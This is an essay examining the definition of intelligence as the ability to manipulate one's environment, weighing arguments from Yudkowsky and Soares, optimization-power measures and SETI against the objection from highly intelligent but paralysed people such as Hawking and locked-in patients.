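# Defining intelligence as the ability to manipulate the environment, and the objections to that definition

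## What the definition says, and how a definition is tested

Intelligence, in everyday speech, is what people have in mind when they call someone clever, quick or good at working things out. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried for over a century to pin the word down, and they still disagree. One group of proposals defines intelligence by its effects. According to the control definition, intelligence is the ability to manipulate the environment, usually towards one's own aims. According to the paraplegic-genius objection, a severely paralysed person can be highly intelligent while controlling very little; a stock example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could not have put an unwilling cat into its carrier. (The name is loose. Paraplegia is paralysis of the legs, and the argument needs someone who can move almost nothing.)

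Much of the current interest in the dispute comes from arguments about AI. If intelligence is control, then a more intelligent machine is more powerful by definition, and nobody has to produce evidence that greater intelligence brings greater power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the writer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. A questioner pointed out that he had in effect defined it as power.

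### Where the definition stands among others

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions often describe intelligence as a property of an individual agent (a person, an animal or a machine) that interacts with an environment. They also often relate it to success at some goal and to how well the agent copes with different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter, who are AI researchers themselves, combined these features into one definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they have also expressed as a formula called universal intelligence.

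The summary fits some entries much better than others. The psychologist Lewis Terman called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and the Longman dictionary defines it as the ability to learn, understand and think about things. Neither mentions a goal or an environment. Legg and Hutter answer that their wording implies learning and understanding, because an agent needs both to succeed in many environments. They may be right, but this makes understanding a means to success, whereas Terman treated thinking as intelligence itself. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) reaches a different result from five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's. It extracts four properties that together make an agent intelligent under all five: motivation, prediction of what will follow from an action, a grasp of causes, and learning from experience. The list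 does not include limbs, tools or money. Comparing existing definitions therefore can't settle whether intelligence is a quality of mind or success in an environment, because the same literature can be summarized either way.

Only two of the 71 definitions explicitly mention changing or manipulating the environment, as the control definition does. One is from the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster, whose *intelligence* entry still includes it: "the ability to apply knowledge to manipulate one's environment or to think abstractly". Because of the "or", someone who thinks abstractly and manipulates nothing satisfies that definition. The other, from the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, defines intelligence as effective adaptation, which can mean changing the environment, changing oneself or finding a new environment. The psychologist Robert Sternberg lists much the same three options in a 1985 definition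 that Lancaster University quotes: "adaptation to, selection and shaping of, real-world environments".

Many other entries mention only adaptation or adjustment, which is weaker than control. A person can adapt to the cold by getting used to it, without changing the environment as they would by lighting a fire. Other definitions are closer to the control definition but add qualifications. David Wechsler, who devised widely used intelligence tests, required a person to "deal effectively with the environment", but also to act purposefully and think rationally. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, confined intelligence to "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes physical strength. The essay *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* similarly argues that many entries in the collection, perhaps especially those from AI researchers,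 cover more than people usually want the word "intelligence" to cover.

### Ability, manipulation, environment

"Ability" has two senses, and the objection applies differently to each. According to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL, an agent has a general ability independently of its situation, while a specific ability concerns what it can do in a particular situation. A pianist in a room without a piano keeps the general ability to play but lacks the specific one. An agent's power is what it can bring about here and now with the body, tools, money and allies it has. If the control definition is about specific abilities, it makes intelligence hard to tell apart from power, and the paralysed genius has little of either. If it is about general abilities, a defender can reply that she still has the ability to manipulate her surroundings and that her body blocks its use. The dispute is then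 over whether her paralysed body counts as part of her situation, as the missing piano is part of the pianist's.

Everyone in this dispute uses "manipulate" to mean more than handling objects. For example, a person who closes a factory by dictating a letter changes the environment more than the person who sweeps its floor. The word also provides no unit for measuring control. One could count the things changed, measure the size of the change, or count the outcomes the agent could have chosen between, and these measures would rank people differently.

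If any change to the environment counted as manipulation, a storm would qualify, since it moves more sand in a night than a harbour engineer does in a year. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that even "the wind blows" and "the sea rages" misapplied active verbs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on abilities. Requiring that the change serve the agent's own aims excludes the storm, but then the definition has to explain what an aim is and whether a thermostat has one. In *Rich Sutton*, a set of reading notes, Andy Matuschak summarises an answer that the AI researcher Richard Sutton took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand its behaviour that way. On that view, whether something is intelligent depends partly on the observer.

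The hardest word in the definition is "environment", because textbooks disagree about whether it includes an agent's own body. In *Agents and Environments*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on AI, an agent consists of a body and a controller. The controller receives signals from the body's sensors and sends commands to its actuators, the parts that act on the world. Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards) instead counts a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of the environment, in a passage reproduced in a forum thread, *The definition of self*. Their rule, which the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also quote, is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment.

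Others doubt that agent and environment can be sharply separated. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) lists this separation first among the strong assumptions it says Legg and Hutter take for granted. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats an agent as embodied when its sensors, its actuators and even the policy by which it picks its actions are part of the environment's state, so that events in the world can alter them, as when an animal loses a limb.

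Whether the paralysed genius has lost intelligence under the control definition depends on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. If her body is part of the agent, paralysis has made her a less capable agent and therefore less intelligent. If her muscles are part of the environment, she is the same agent as before, and paralysis has only changed her surroundings, as a locked door would. Her intelligence has then fallen only if the definition is based solely on the surroundings she happens to be in, and not on others she might have been in.

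### Defining by measuring

Some people who define intelligence by its effects want a definition they can apply without referring to anything hidden inside the head. Their model is the operational definition, which fixes a term's meaning by the observation or procedure used to apply it. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down. He therefore had good reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it.

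Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, applied the idea to length. To measure an object, we lay a rod along it with one end flush, mark where the other end falls, move the rod up to the mark, and count how many times it fits. For Bridgman, length is whatever that procedure determines: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Nobody can lay a rod from here to a star, so astronomers use light and a chain of inference instead. Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that, because the operations differ, this is strictly a different concept and should have a different name. He allowed one name for both only as a practical matter, when the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both apply.

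Psychology already had its own example in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, where Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant something modest by the line, though people often quote it as dogma or as a joke. He had noticed that people keep roughly the same score when they retake a test, and roughly the same rank when they take a different one. He concluded that the tests measured something stable, and he proposed to call it intelligence "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", though he would have preferred a technical word. He also compared tested intelligence to power in physics, the work done in a given time, and special skills to the machines through which alone power shows itself. Boring was not puzzled that competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, because they had the skill and had presumably taken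 longer to acquire it.

The control definition can take the same form, with intelligence defined as the result of putting an agent in a situation and recording how far it changes things to suit itself. But the test and the record of control are two different procedures, which raises the standard difficulty with operational definitions. The British philosopher L. J. Russell argued in 1928, as *Operationism again* recounts, that if different procedures make different concepts, then two rulers give two concepts of length, and so does one ruler used on two occasions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Carl Hempel worried that science would break up into an endless number of concepts with no laws to connect them.

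The paralysed genius is such a case. Both procedures apply to her, provided that the test does not require her hands, and they give different results. By Bridgman's own rule, the two should then not share a name, and we should speak of test-intelligence and control-intelligence. That would end the dispute, but it creates a problem for the control definition, because a strict operational definition cannot be wrong. If the word means only the procedure, it makes no sense to ask whether the procedure is a valid measure, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Donald Gillies. Anyone who thinks that control captures what intelligence *really* is therefore needs a concept that goes beyond the procedure.

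What a thing is differs from how people measure it and from what counts as evidence of it. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, but he did not deny that hunger is a feeling. A rat's rush to the dish would be evidence of hunger, not the feeling itself or the measure of it. These differences are easy to overlook with length because people measure it so well. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) attacked claims about the army's intelligence tests. He objected that an intelligence test is nothing like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks.

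A bridge that stands is evidence of its designer's intelligence, and a proof that a paralysed mathematician dictates letter by letter is evidence of the mathematician's. Someone who cannot communicate may leave no such evidence but still be thinking. The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of agent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes AI systems that combine superhuman ability with mistakes few humans would make, so one blunder or one brilliant result is a poorer guide to such a system's other abilities than to a person's. A critic of the control definition can therefore agree that control is good evidence of intelligence, even the best evidence, and still deny that the word "intelligence" means control.

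### What a counterexample can do

Philosophers usually test a definition by breaking it into conditions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk. This means that having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant, and that being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. These two statements are equivalent, so one elephant without a trunk would refute both. Finding a trunk on some other animal would refute only the further claim that having a trunk is sufficient for being an elephant.

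Defining intelligence as control implies that control is both necessary for intelligence (whatever is intelligent has control) and sufficient for it (whatever has control is intelligent). An intelligent agent without control would disprove only the first claim, and a controlling agent without intelligence would disprove only the second. The paraplegic genius objection is aimed at the first claim, so answering it does not defend the second.

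There is a complication, because the control definition is mostly about degree. Write I(a) for the intelligence of agent a, and C(a) for its control. The claim is then

I(a) > I(b) if and only if C(a) > C(b).

Refuting the definition requires comparing two people. A physicist who writes through a computer has some control over his environment, so his case alone is compatible with the view that intelligence requires some control. But an able-bodied neighbour of ordinary intelligence can do more of what she wants in a day than he can. If he is more intelligent and she has more control, the definition fails because it ranks her as the more intelligent.

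Whether that failure matters depends on what kind of definition this is. A descriptive definition reports how people use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) grades descriptive definitions by whether they have counterexamples. The weakest grade requires that there be no actual counterexamples, and a stronger grade requires that there be no possible ones. Because some brilliant people are severely paralyzed, the control definition fails even the weakest grade as a report of usage, unless one of the readings of "ability" or "environment" above accommodates them.

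A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning that need not match earlier use. If someone announces that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, nobody can object that raimexes are really something else. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book about AI, openly stipulates a meaning for "intelligence". It replaces the word with "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning success at steering the future across many kinds of task relative to the resources spent, and adds that a clash with the reader's own notion "doesn't matter". That is correct for a stipulation, as long as the writer keeps to it. If someone stipulates that intelligence means control, then calls a program intelligent because it is superb at mathematics, they cannot conclude that it will control a great deal, because they have used the word in two different senses.

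Most serious proposals fall between report and stipulation. Rudolf Carnap called them explications: replacements for a vague everyday concept that keep its central uses and give up some of the others for the sake of science. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria to definitions of intelligence. A good replacement should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful (it should help in stating general laws) and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would fail on similarity. Carnap did not demand a perfect match, however. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gave up part of the old usage and got a more useful category. A defender of the control definition can treat the paralysed genius the same way, as a case that the better concept reclassifies,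 but then has to show what is gained by reclassifying it.

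## The case for defining intelligence by control of the environment

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against building AI systems more capable than people. They hold that intelligence consists of predicting the world and steering it. Someone predicts well if she expects what she then observes, and steers well if she brings about the outcomes she prefers. Steering is close to what the control definition means by manipulating the environment.

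Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of their book's online supplement. A rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel have almost no parts in common, but they are all engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence the same way, as whatever "does the work of intelligence". That phrase would be circular on its own, but they go on to say that the work is predicting and steering.

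The comparison leaves open whether steering means choosing the action that best serves one's aims or actually getting the outcome. When a car is up on blocks, the engine still turns the crankshaft but the car goes nowhere. Whether the engine is doing its work depends on whether that work is turning the shaft or moving the car. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write about outcomes. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which steers the board into positions where it has checkmated its opponent. The difference is hard to see in chess, though, because a program that has picked the winning move has nothing left to do.

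### Good predictors agree, good steerers need not

Yudkowsky and Soares think that prediction has an objective measure and steering does not. Suppose a researcher is training a program to say how likely it is that the sky outside is blue. If she rewards the program with whatever number it gives to the true answer, it will soon learn to give every answer an enormous number. She can prevent that by making the numbers add up to 100%, but the scoring still rewards exaggeration. If the sky is blue eight times in ten, a program that always puts 100% on blue scores 0.8 on average, while a program that puts the correct 80% on blue and 20% on the alternative scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64 because they leave out the second term, but the exaggerated prediction scores higher either way.)

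Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes this. If the program puts probability p on blue, its average score is

0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p),

which is highest when p = 0.8. Putting 100% on blue now brings an infinite penalty the first time the sky is grey. Other scoring rules also reward honesty. Only the logarithm, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, also gives the same total whether the program answers one question about the sky and the wetness of the ground together or two questions about them separately.

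They argue that two minds with the same information will make more similar predictions as they get better at predicting, because there is only one reality to check predictions against. Any good program that predicts the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid. Two excellent forecasters who have read different newspapers can still disagree, because they have different information.

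Steering has what they call a free parameter, the destination. Two opposing generals can be equally skilled and want opposite results. If Alice hates pineapple and Bob loves it, getting a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. People with different goals may still share much of the same skill. For example, a driving instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go. But an observer who knew everything a person had changed still couldn't tell how much control she had without knowing what she wanted.

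In practice, prediction and steering depend on each other. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design an experiment, build it, and perhaps change course partway through because the magnets are too weak, all of which is steering. Yudkowsky and Soares even count choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, as steering, though it requires no physical action. Their definition is therefore broader than the control definition. Someone who predicted superbly but changed nothing outside her own head would still be doing much of the work they call intelligence.

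### What the formal results support

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "various formal results" back their division of intelligence into predicting and steering. The supplement explains two of these results, the logarithmic scoring rule and the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem, of which only the theorem bears on steering.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between gambles whose probabilities it knows. They assumed that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences never run in a circle. They also assumed that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which one the agent prefers. If these assumptions hold, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the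 higher average utility.

If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, we can give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. If she finds tea exactly as good as a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, then tea has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains, only the ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful, so it makes no sense to say that one person's coffee has twice the utility of another's.

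Yudkowsky and Soares take the theorem to show, roughly, that an agent either wastes something or behaves as if it had a set of beliefs and a utility function. They illustrate the waste with Aesop's fox, who lets what he can get affect what he believes. He jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they were sour. If a rabbit later offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refuses, he has either turned down a bargain or wasted his energy jumping for grapes he didn't want.

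This is not enough to support a definition of intelligence. The theorem starts from known probabilities, so it does not show where an agent's beliefs come from. The statistician Leonard Savage derived beliefs and utilities together in 1954, but he needed further assumptions. More importantly, the theorem is about whether choices are consistent, not whether they succeed. A consistent agent may have very few options, and an agent that doesn't care what happens satisfies every condition, because all outcomes can have the same utility. The theorem does support treating an agent's goal as a free parameter, since it places no limit on which outcomes an agent may value. But it includes no measure of how much an agent controls, and it can't show that "intelligence" should mean control.

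Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate their definition of intelligence and do not base it on the theorem or anything else. "Words are just words," they write, and they have no problem with people who define intelligence differently in other contexts. The *Reason* magazine article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* nevertheless accuses them of smuggling their conclusion about AI into the definition. Because they state the definition openly, the accusation succeeds only if they switch to another meaning somewhere in the argument.

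### Why define intelligence by its effects

As the engine comparison suggests, an advantage of the control definition is that it applies to people, animals, machines and any aliens there may be. A definition that required neurons would exclude Stockfish regardless of how it plays. Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher at Google, argues for the same approach in *What is Intelligence?* using the example of an imaginary artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes. A patient who needs a transplant won't care what the device is made of as long as it works as a kidney. Agüera y Arcas thinks we should judge brains and programs by their function too.

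This is a good argument against tying intelligence to a particular material. It is a weaker argument for defining intelligence by control, because control is only one of the functions that might define it. Working out a proof is also a function that a brain or a computer can perform. A definition of intelligence as the ability to solve problems, whether or not anyone acts on the solutions, would apply just as widely.

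The definition's defenders also value it because it doesn't require a theory of the mind. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people made fire long before they understood the chemistry of combustion. They suggest treating "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that we don't yet understand well. A machine that did world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have the same effect on the world even if some people objected that it reasoned too differently from a human to be truly intelligent.

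But the definition still relies partly on the mind, because applying it requires knowing what the agent wants, and wants are usually thought of as mental. Stockfish's aim is easy to identify because everyone knows what counts as winning at chess. With a crow, a company or a stranger, an observer has to infer the aim from the same behaviour that is supposed to show how well the agent achieves it.

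Control is also observable. Anyone can check whether a forecast came true or a king is in checkmate, whereas disputes about a hidden quality of mind are hard to settle. Agüera y Arcas thinks scientists should distrust any claim that a thing passes every test we can devise for being X and yet is really Y. He is defending the intelligence of AI systems, but a defender of the control definition could use the same argument against someone who denies that a highly effective agent is intelligent. The argument supports the definition less well when an agent has little effect on the world but passes other observable tests, such as solving reasoning problems.

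The final argument is that intelligence matters because of the control it gives. Yudkowsky and Soares note that over the last thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They want a word for whatever it is about human brains that let people walk on the moon and gave them control over the fate of the planet. I think this is the argument that persuades most people, but it confuses a cause with its effects. If the word names whatever in human brains made the moon landing possible, then intelligence is a property of brains that often leads to control but can exist without it, and a critic of the control definition would accept that.

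Yudkowsky and Soares say they attach the label to "the capabilities, rather than to specific internal processes". A system can have a capability without producing the outcome, just as an engine in a crate can turn a shaft even though it isn't turning one now. Read this way, their definition is close to the "general ability" reading of the control definition, on which an agent keeps its intelligence when circumstances stop it from acting.

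### Measuring control in bits

A definition based on control would be more useful if we could measure how much control an agent has. Yudkowsky proposed a measure in a 2008 blog post called *Measuring Optimization Power*. "Optimization" here means pushing the world towards outcomes the agent prefers, and the measure depends on how small a target the agent hit.

Imagine a machine with ten on-off switches. It has 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, and its owner has ranked them all from best to worst. She sets the switches, and we count how many settings are at least as good, by her own ranking, as the one she reached. We include the one she reached. Dividing by 1,024 gives the chance that a random setting would have been at least as good. To express that as a number of bits, we turn the fraction upside down and take its logarithm to base 2:

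optimization power = log2(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached).

If she reached her favourite setting, the fraction is one in 1,024 and her optimization power is log2(1,024) = 10 bits. If she reached her fourth favourite, the fraction is 4 in 1,024, or one in 256, which gives 8 bits. The worst setting gives 0 bits, because every setting is at least as good. Each extra bit means the target was half as large. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the odds quickly involve numbers too large to work with easily. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

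The number of bits depends on how improbable an outcome was, not on how important it is. Yudkowsky imagines a single two-position switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Putting it in the right position takes only one bit, compared with ten bits for finding the owner's favorite setting on the ten-switch machine. This fits badly with the argument that we should define intelligence as control because control is what matters.

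Calculating the number requires knowing the agent's preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so an observer who decided afterwards that a mind had wanted that sequence could credit the mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that the assumption of a mind with certain preferences improve our predictions by more than it adds in complexity. Some of the evidence is used to work out what the mind wants, and only the rest can show how powerful it is. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to suppose that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" predicts the flips just as well.

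One also needs to know what would have happened without the agent. Counting settings treats them all as equally likely, which may be fine for switches but doesn't work for most real situations. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Ten bits then means the default chance was one in 1,024. A commenter on that post gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. With default probabilities, the person who finds one in the desert correctly gets more bits. But someone has to estimate the default probability of getting a taco in a desert, and the commenter thinks that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically".

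The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort and, one would think, the same intelligence, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits because of what somebody connected to the buttons.

Luck is another difficulty. Winning a one-in-ten-million lottery with a random ticket scores about 23 bits, but nobody would call it a sign of intelligence. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore also scores actions, by averaging over their possible outcomes. Most lottery tickets lose, so buying one scores far less than winning. An average above zero still doesn't prove skill, because someone who set the ten switches at random would average about 1.4 bits.

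Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. He offers it as a standard to aim at, and it is useful as one because it shows that a claim about control is incomplete without preferences and a baseline. But it does not make control as easy to observe as the definition's defenders suggest.

When the economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments how the idea differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in an arbitrary domain. His full definition also accounts for the resources spent and the range of domains. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but they admit that they can't quantify the environments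 well enough to make this a formal definition.

### Other versions of the view

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak observes that many people agree, however they define intelligence, that the more of it one has, the more one can affect one's environment. He reports this as common ground and does not offer it as a definition. An ability can increase with intelligence without being what intelligence is, just as taller people can reach higher shelves although height is not the ability to reach them.

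Barak compares intelligence with physical strength. The athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, and Barak is much weaker than she is. But if he drove a forklift, he and the forklift together would be stronger than her. He concludes that if we measure strength by what we can do with it, it makes sense to treat it as a property of a system rather than an individual. He thinks AI language models could be forklifts for intelligence, which a person or another program could use for its own goals. A defender of the control definition who accepts this has to specify which system is being measured, because a person who starts using a better model becomes part of a more intelligent system even if her own mind hasn't changed.

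Another version specifies that what an intelligent system controls is energy. It defines intelligence as how well a system uses information and feedback to direct energy into work that serves its goals, while adapting to changing conditions. Every physical action takes energy, so the definition covers a plant that bends towards the light as well as an engineer who designs a dam. It excludes a hurricane, which releases a great deal of energy without using information to direct it. Because intelligence here depends on how well a system directs energy rather than how much, the operator of a power station isn't more intelligent than a chess master just because she controls more energy. I find this an improvement, but it gives up part of the original idea, since an agent with very little energy at its disposal could be extremely intelligent if it used that energy well.

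Agüera y Arcas is harder to classify, because his book holds that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. However, *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) summarizes his view of intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. In interviews, he connects prediction with action. He told Julien Crockett, in *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), that intelligence is about modelling the world, oneself and others in order to "get on more successfully and persist through time". In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he asked what the point of having a brain would be if you couldn't act in a way that changes your future, and described brains as predicting several possible futures, depending on what one does, and picking the better one.

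That question is about why brains evolved, but what something evolved to do need not define what it is. Legs evolved for movement, but a horse still has legs when it is asleep. His definition also covers very simple organisms. He told Crockett that any living system has to be intelligent, and he told the Poggio Lab that it makes little sense to deny intelligence to mushrooms or bacteria. People who want one definition for all kinds of agent may welcome this, but anyone who wants the word to mark what separates people from chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, would have to rely almost entirely on a measure of degree.

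Astronomers who look for intelligent aliens have a more practical reason to judge intelligence by its effects, because they can't give an alien a test. In *Detecting Intelligence*, Jill Tarter and Jim Miller write that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, has a "very pragmatic definition of intelligence", which is the ability to build a transmitter. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) defines the "intelligence" in SETI slightly more broadly, as the ability to deliberately engineer technology that astronomers might detect.

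SETI astronomers are careful about equating intelligence with technology, even though their field looks as if it is built on the control definition. The committee called definitions of intelligence "slippery", noted that they are much broader than technology, and advised against using "intelligent" to mean "technological" in general. Tarter, one of the pioneers of the field, said more bluntly at a committee meeting that SETI can't define intelligence or detect it remotely and uses technology as a proxy, according to Live Science's *'Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence' Needs a New Name, SETI Pioneer Says*. In a 2007 article quoted in *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), she had argued more formally that if astronomers find evidence of "technology that modifies its environment in ways that are detectable", they may infer that intelligent technologists existed at some time.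 *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026), which describes the SETI Institute's largest campaign with the Allen Telescope Array in California, also treats technology as a proxy for intelligent life.

Technology can be evidence of intelligence only if the two are different things. The absence of radio signals doesn't rule out intelligence, since a planet's inhabitants might be intelligent but have no radios. Taken literally, the transmitter definition would mean that Isaac Newton was not intelligent, nor was anyone else on Earth until the nineteenth century. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026) accepts the definition as useful for observers, but objects that it leaves out whatever traces intelligence produces in the long period between the origin of life and the invention of radio.

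## The paraplegic genius: high intelligence with little control

The paraplegic-genius objection is easiest to assess as a short argument about one person:

1. If intelligence is the ability to manipulate the environment, someone who loses most of that ability loses most of her intelligence.
2. A person who becomes paralysed overnight loses most of her ability to manipulate the environment.
3. She does not lose most of her intelligence.
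4. Therefore, intelligence is not the ability to manipulate the environment.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the control definition has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning during the argument.

The argument compares a person with herself a day earlier, when her knowledge, aims and way of reasoning were the same. This makes it harder to dismiss than a comparison between a paralysed physicist and an able-bodied neighbour, which would require weighing a talent for physics against a talent for running a household. The person needn't be a genius, but using one as the example makes the third premise vivid, because nobody doubts that Stephen Hawking was intelligent.

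The argument would also work with a weaker word than "most". If intelligence is control, losing any control means losing some intelligence, so a man who breaks both wrists becomes slightly less intelligent until they heal.

### How much paralysis the argument needs

The objection is named after paraplegia, but paraplegics can still use their hands and voice, so the premise that the genius has little control over the environment looks false. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, could not walk unaided, but he governed the United States for twelve years.

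Tetraplegia affects all four limbs, and someone who has it may be unable to lift a cup. But most people with tetraplegia can still talk, which is enough to dictate a will or run a company.

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, through which the brain sends its commands to the body. The patient is awake and can hear and understand, but can't speak and can usually move only by blinking and looking up and down. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a memoir in this condition by blinking his left eye when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. In the complete form, the patient can't move even the eyes.

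The second premise is most convincing for locked-in patients, but the third becomes harder to check as paralysis gets worse. People show their intelligence by speaking, writing or pointing, so no ordinary test can show how well a completely locked-in patient reasons. The best case for the objection is therefore someone like Bauby, who had almost no control over his surroundings but could still answer questions.

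Psychologists can test such patients by asking questions that they can answer with a blink or a glance. The condition is rare, and the groups tested have been small. Reasoning and memory can survive nearly intact when the damage is confined to the brainstem, though some patients, particularly those with damage elsewhere in the brain, have trouble with attention or memory. These results support the objection, which requires only that some patients reason well and control little. Researchers can rarely compare a patient's abilities before and after the stroke, because hardly anyone takes cognitive tests shortly before having one.

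Speech implants allow the opposite comparison, because they restore control. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech. The patient tries to say sentences, and a computer learns which patterns of brain activity go with which sounds. It then turns new attempts into text or a synthetic voice. People who could no longer speak intelligibly have produced dozens of words a minute this way.

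Suppose a woman who spells with her eyes manages one word every two minutes, and an implant raises that a hundredfold, to 50 words a minute. Her control probably increases by less than that, since the first few words she can get out ("I'm in pain", "call my sister") matter more than the next thousand, but it still increases a great deal. On the control definition, the implant has made her much more intelligent. It is more natural to say that she can now tell people what she was already thinking.

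That description rests on a reasonable presumption. Speech-implant trials are designed to measure how fast and how accurately a system decodes words, not whether the patient reasons as she did before. The decoding software also contributes to what she says, typically by using a language model to choose likely words. A defender of the definition could say that the woman and her implant together form a more intelligent system, much as a man and his forklift form a stronger one. But the objection is about the woman's own intelligence, and this reply gives no reason to think that it has changed.

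### Hawking's cat, and Hawking without a body

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the best-known use of Hawking in this debate in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words. He imagines Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski adds that the same would be true if Hawking had spent his career studying cats instead of physics.

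Cegłowski expects the complaint that choosing a disabled man is cheating or offensive. He answers that an AI would also begin without a body, on a server, and would have to talk to people to achieve its goals. In what he calls a stronger version, the cat's owner is Albert Einstein, described as burly and muscular. Einstein could try force, but Cegłowski thinks the cat would fight back hard, and force has nothing to do with intelligence.

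Hawking fails with his cat because his body won't do what he wants. Einstein's body works, but he struggles with his cat because cleverness is of little use against a frightened animal with claws. Einstein's case is therefore better evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee success, but worse evidence against defining intelligence as control, since failing to manage one cat reduces a person's control over the world by very little. The same is true of Hawking's cat if we ignore everything else he couldn't do, and in practice he could have asked someone to pick it up.

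Cegłowski assumes that Hawking has an "overpowering advantage in intelligence" over the cat. His audience had no trouble following him, which suggests that people ordinarily use "intelligence" to mean something that can exist without control.

Ten years later, Hawking was used as an example on the other side of the debate about AI. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, argues that current language models are generally intelligent, meaning that they can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. One objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and his co-authors answer that people would credit intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, and to a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and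 that this did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence." A reader quoted their answer in the discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

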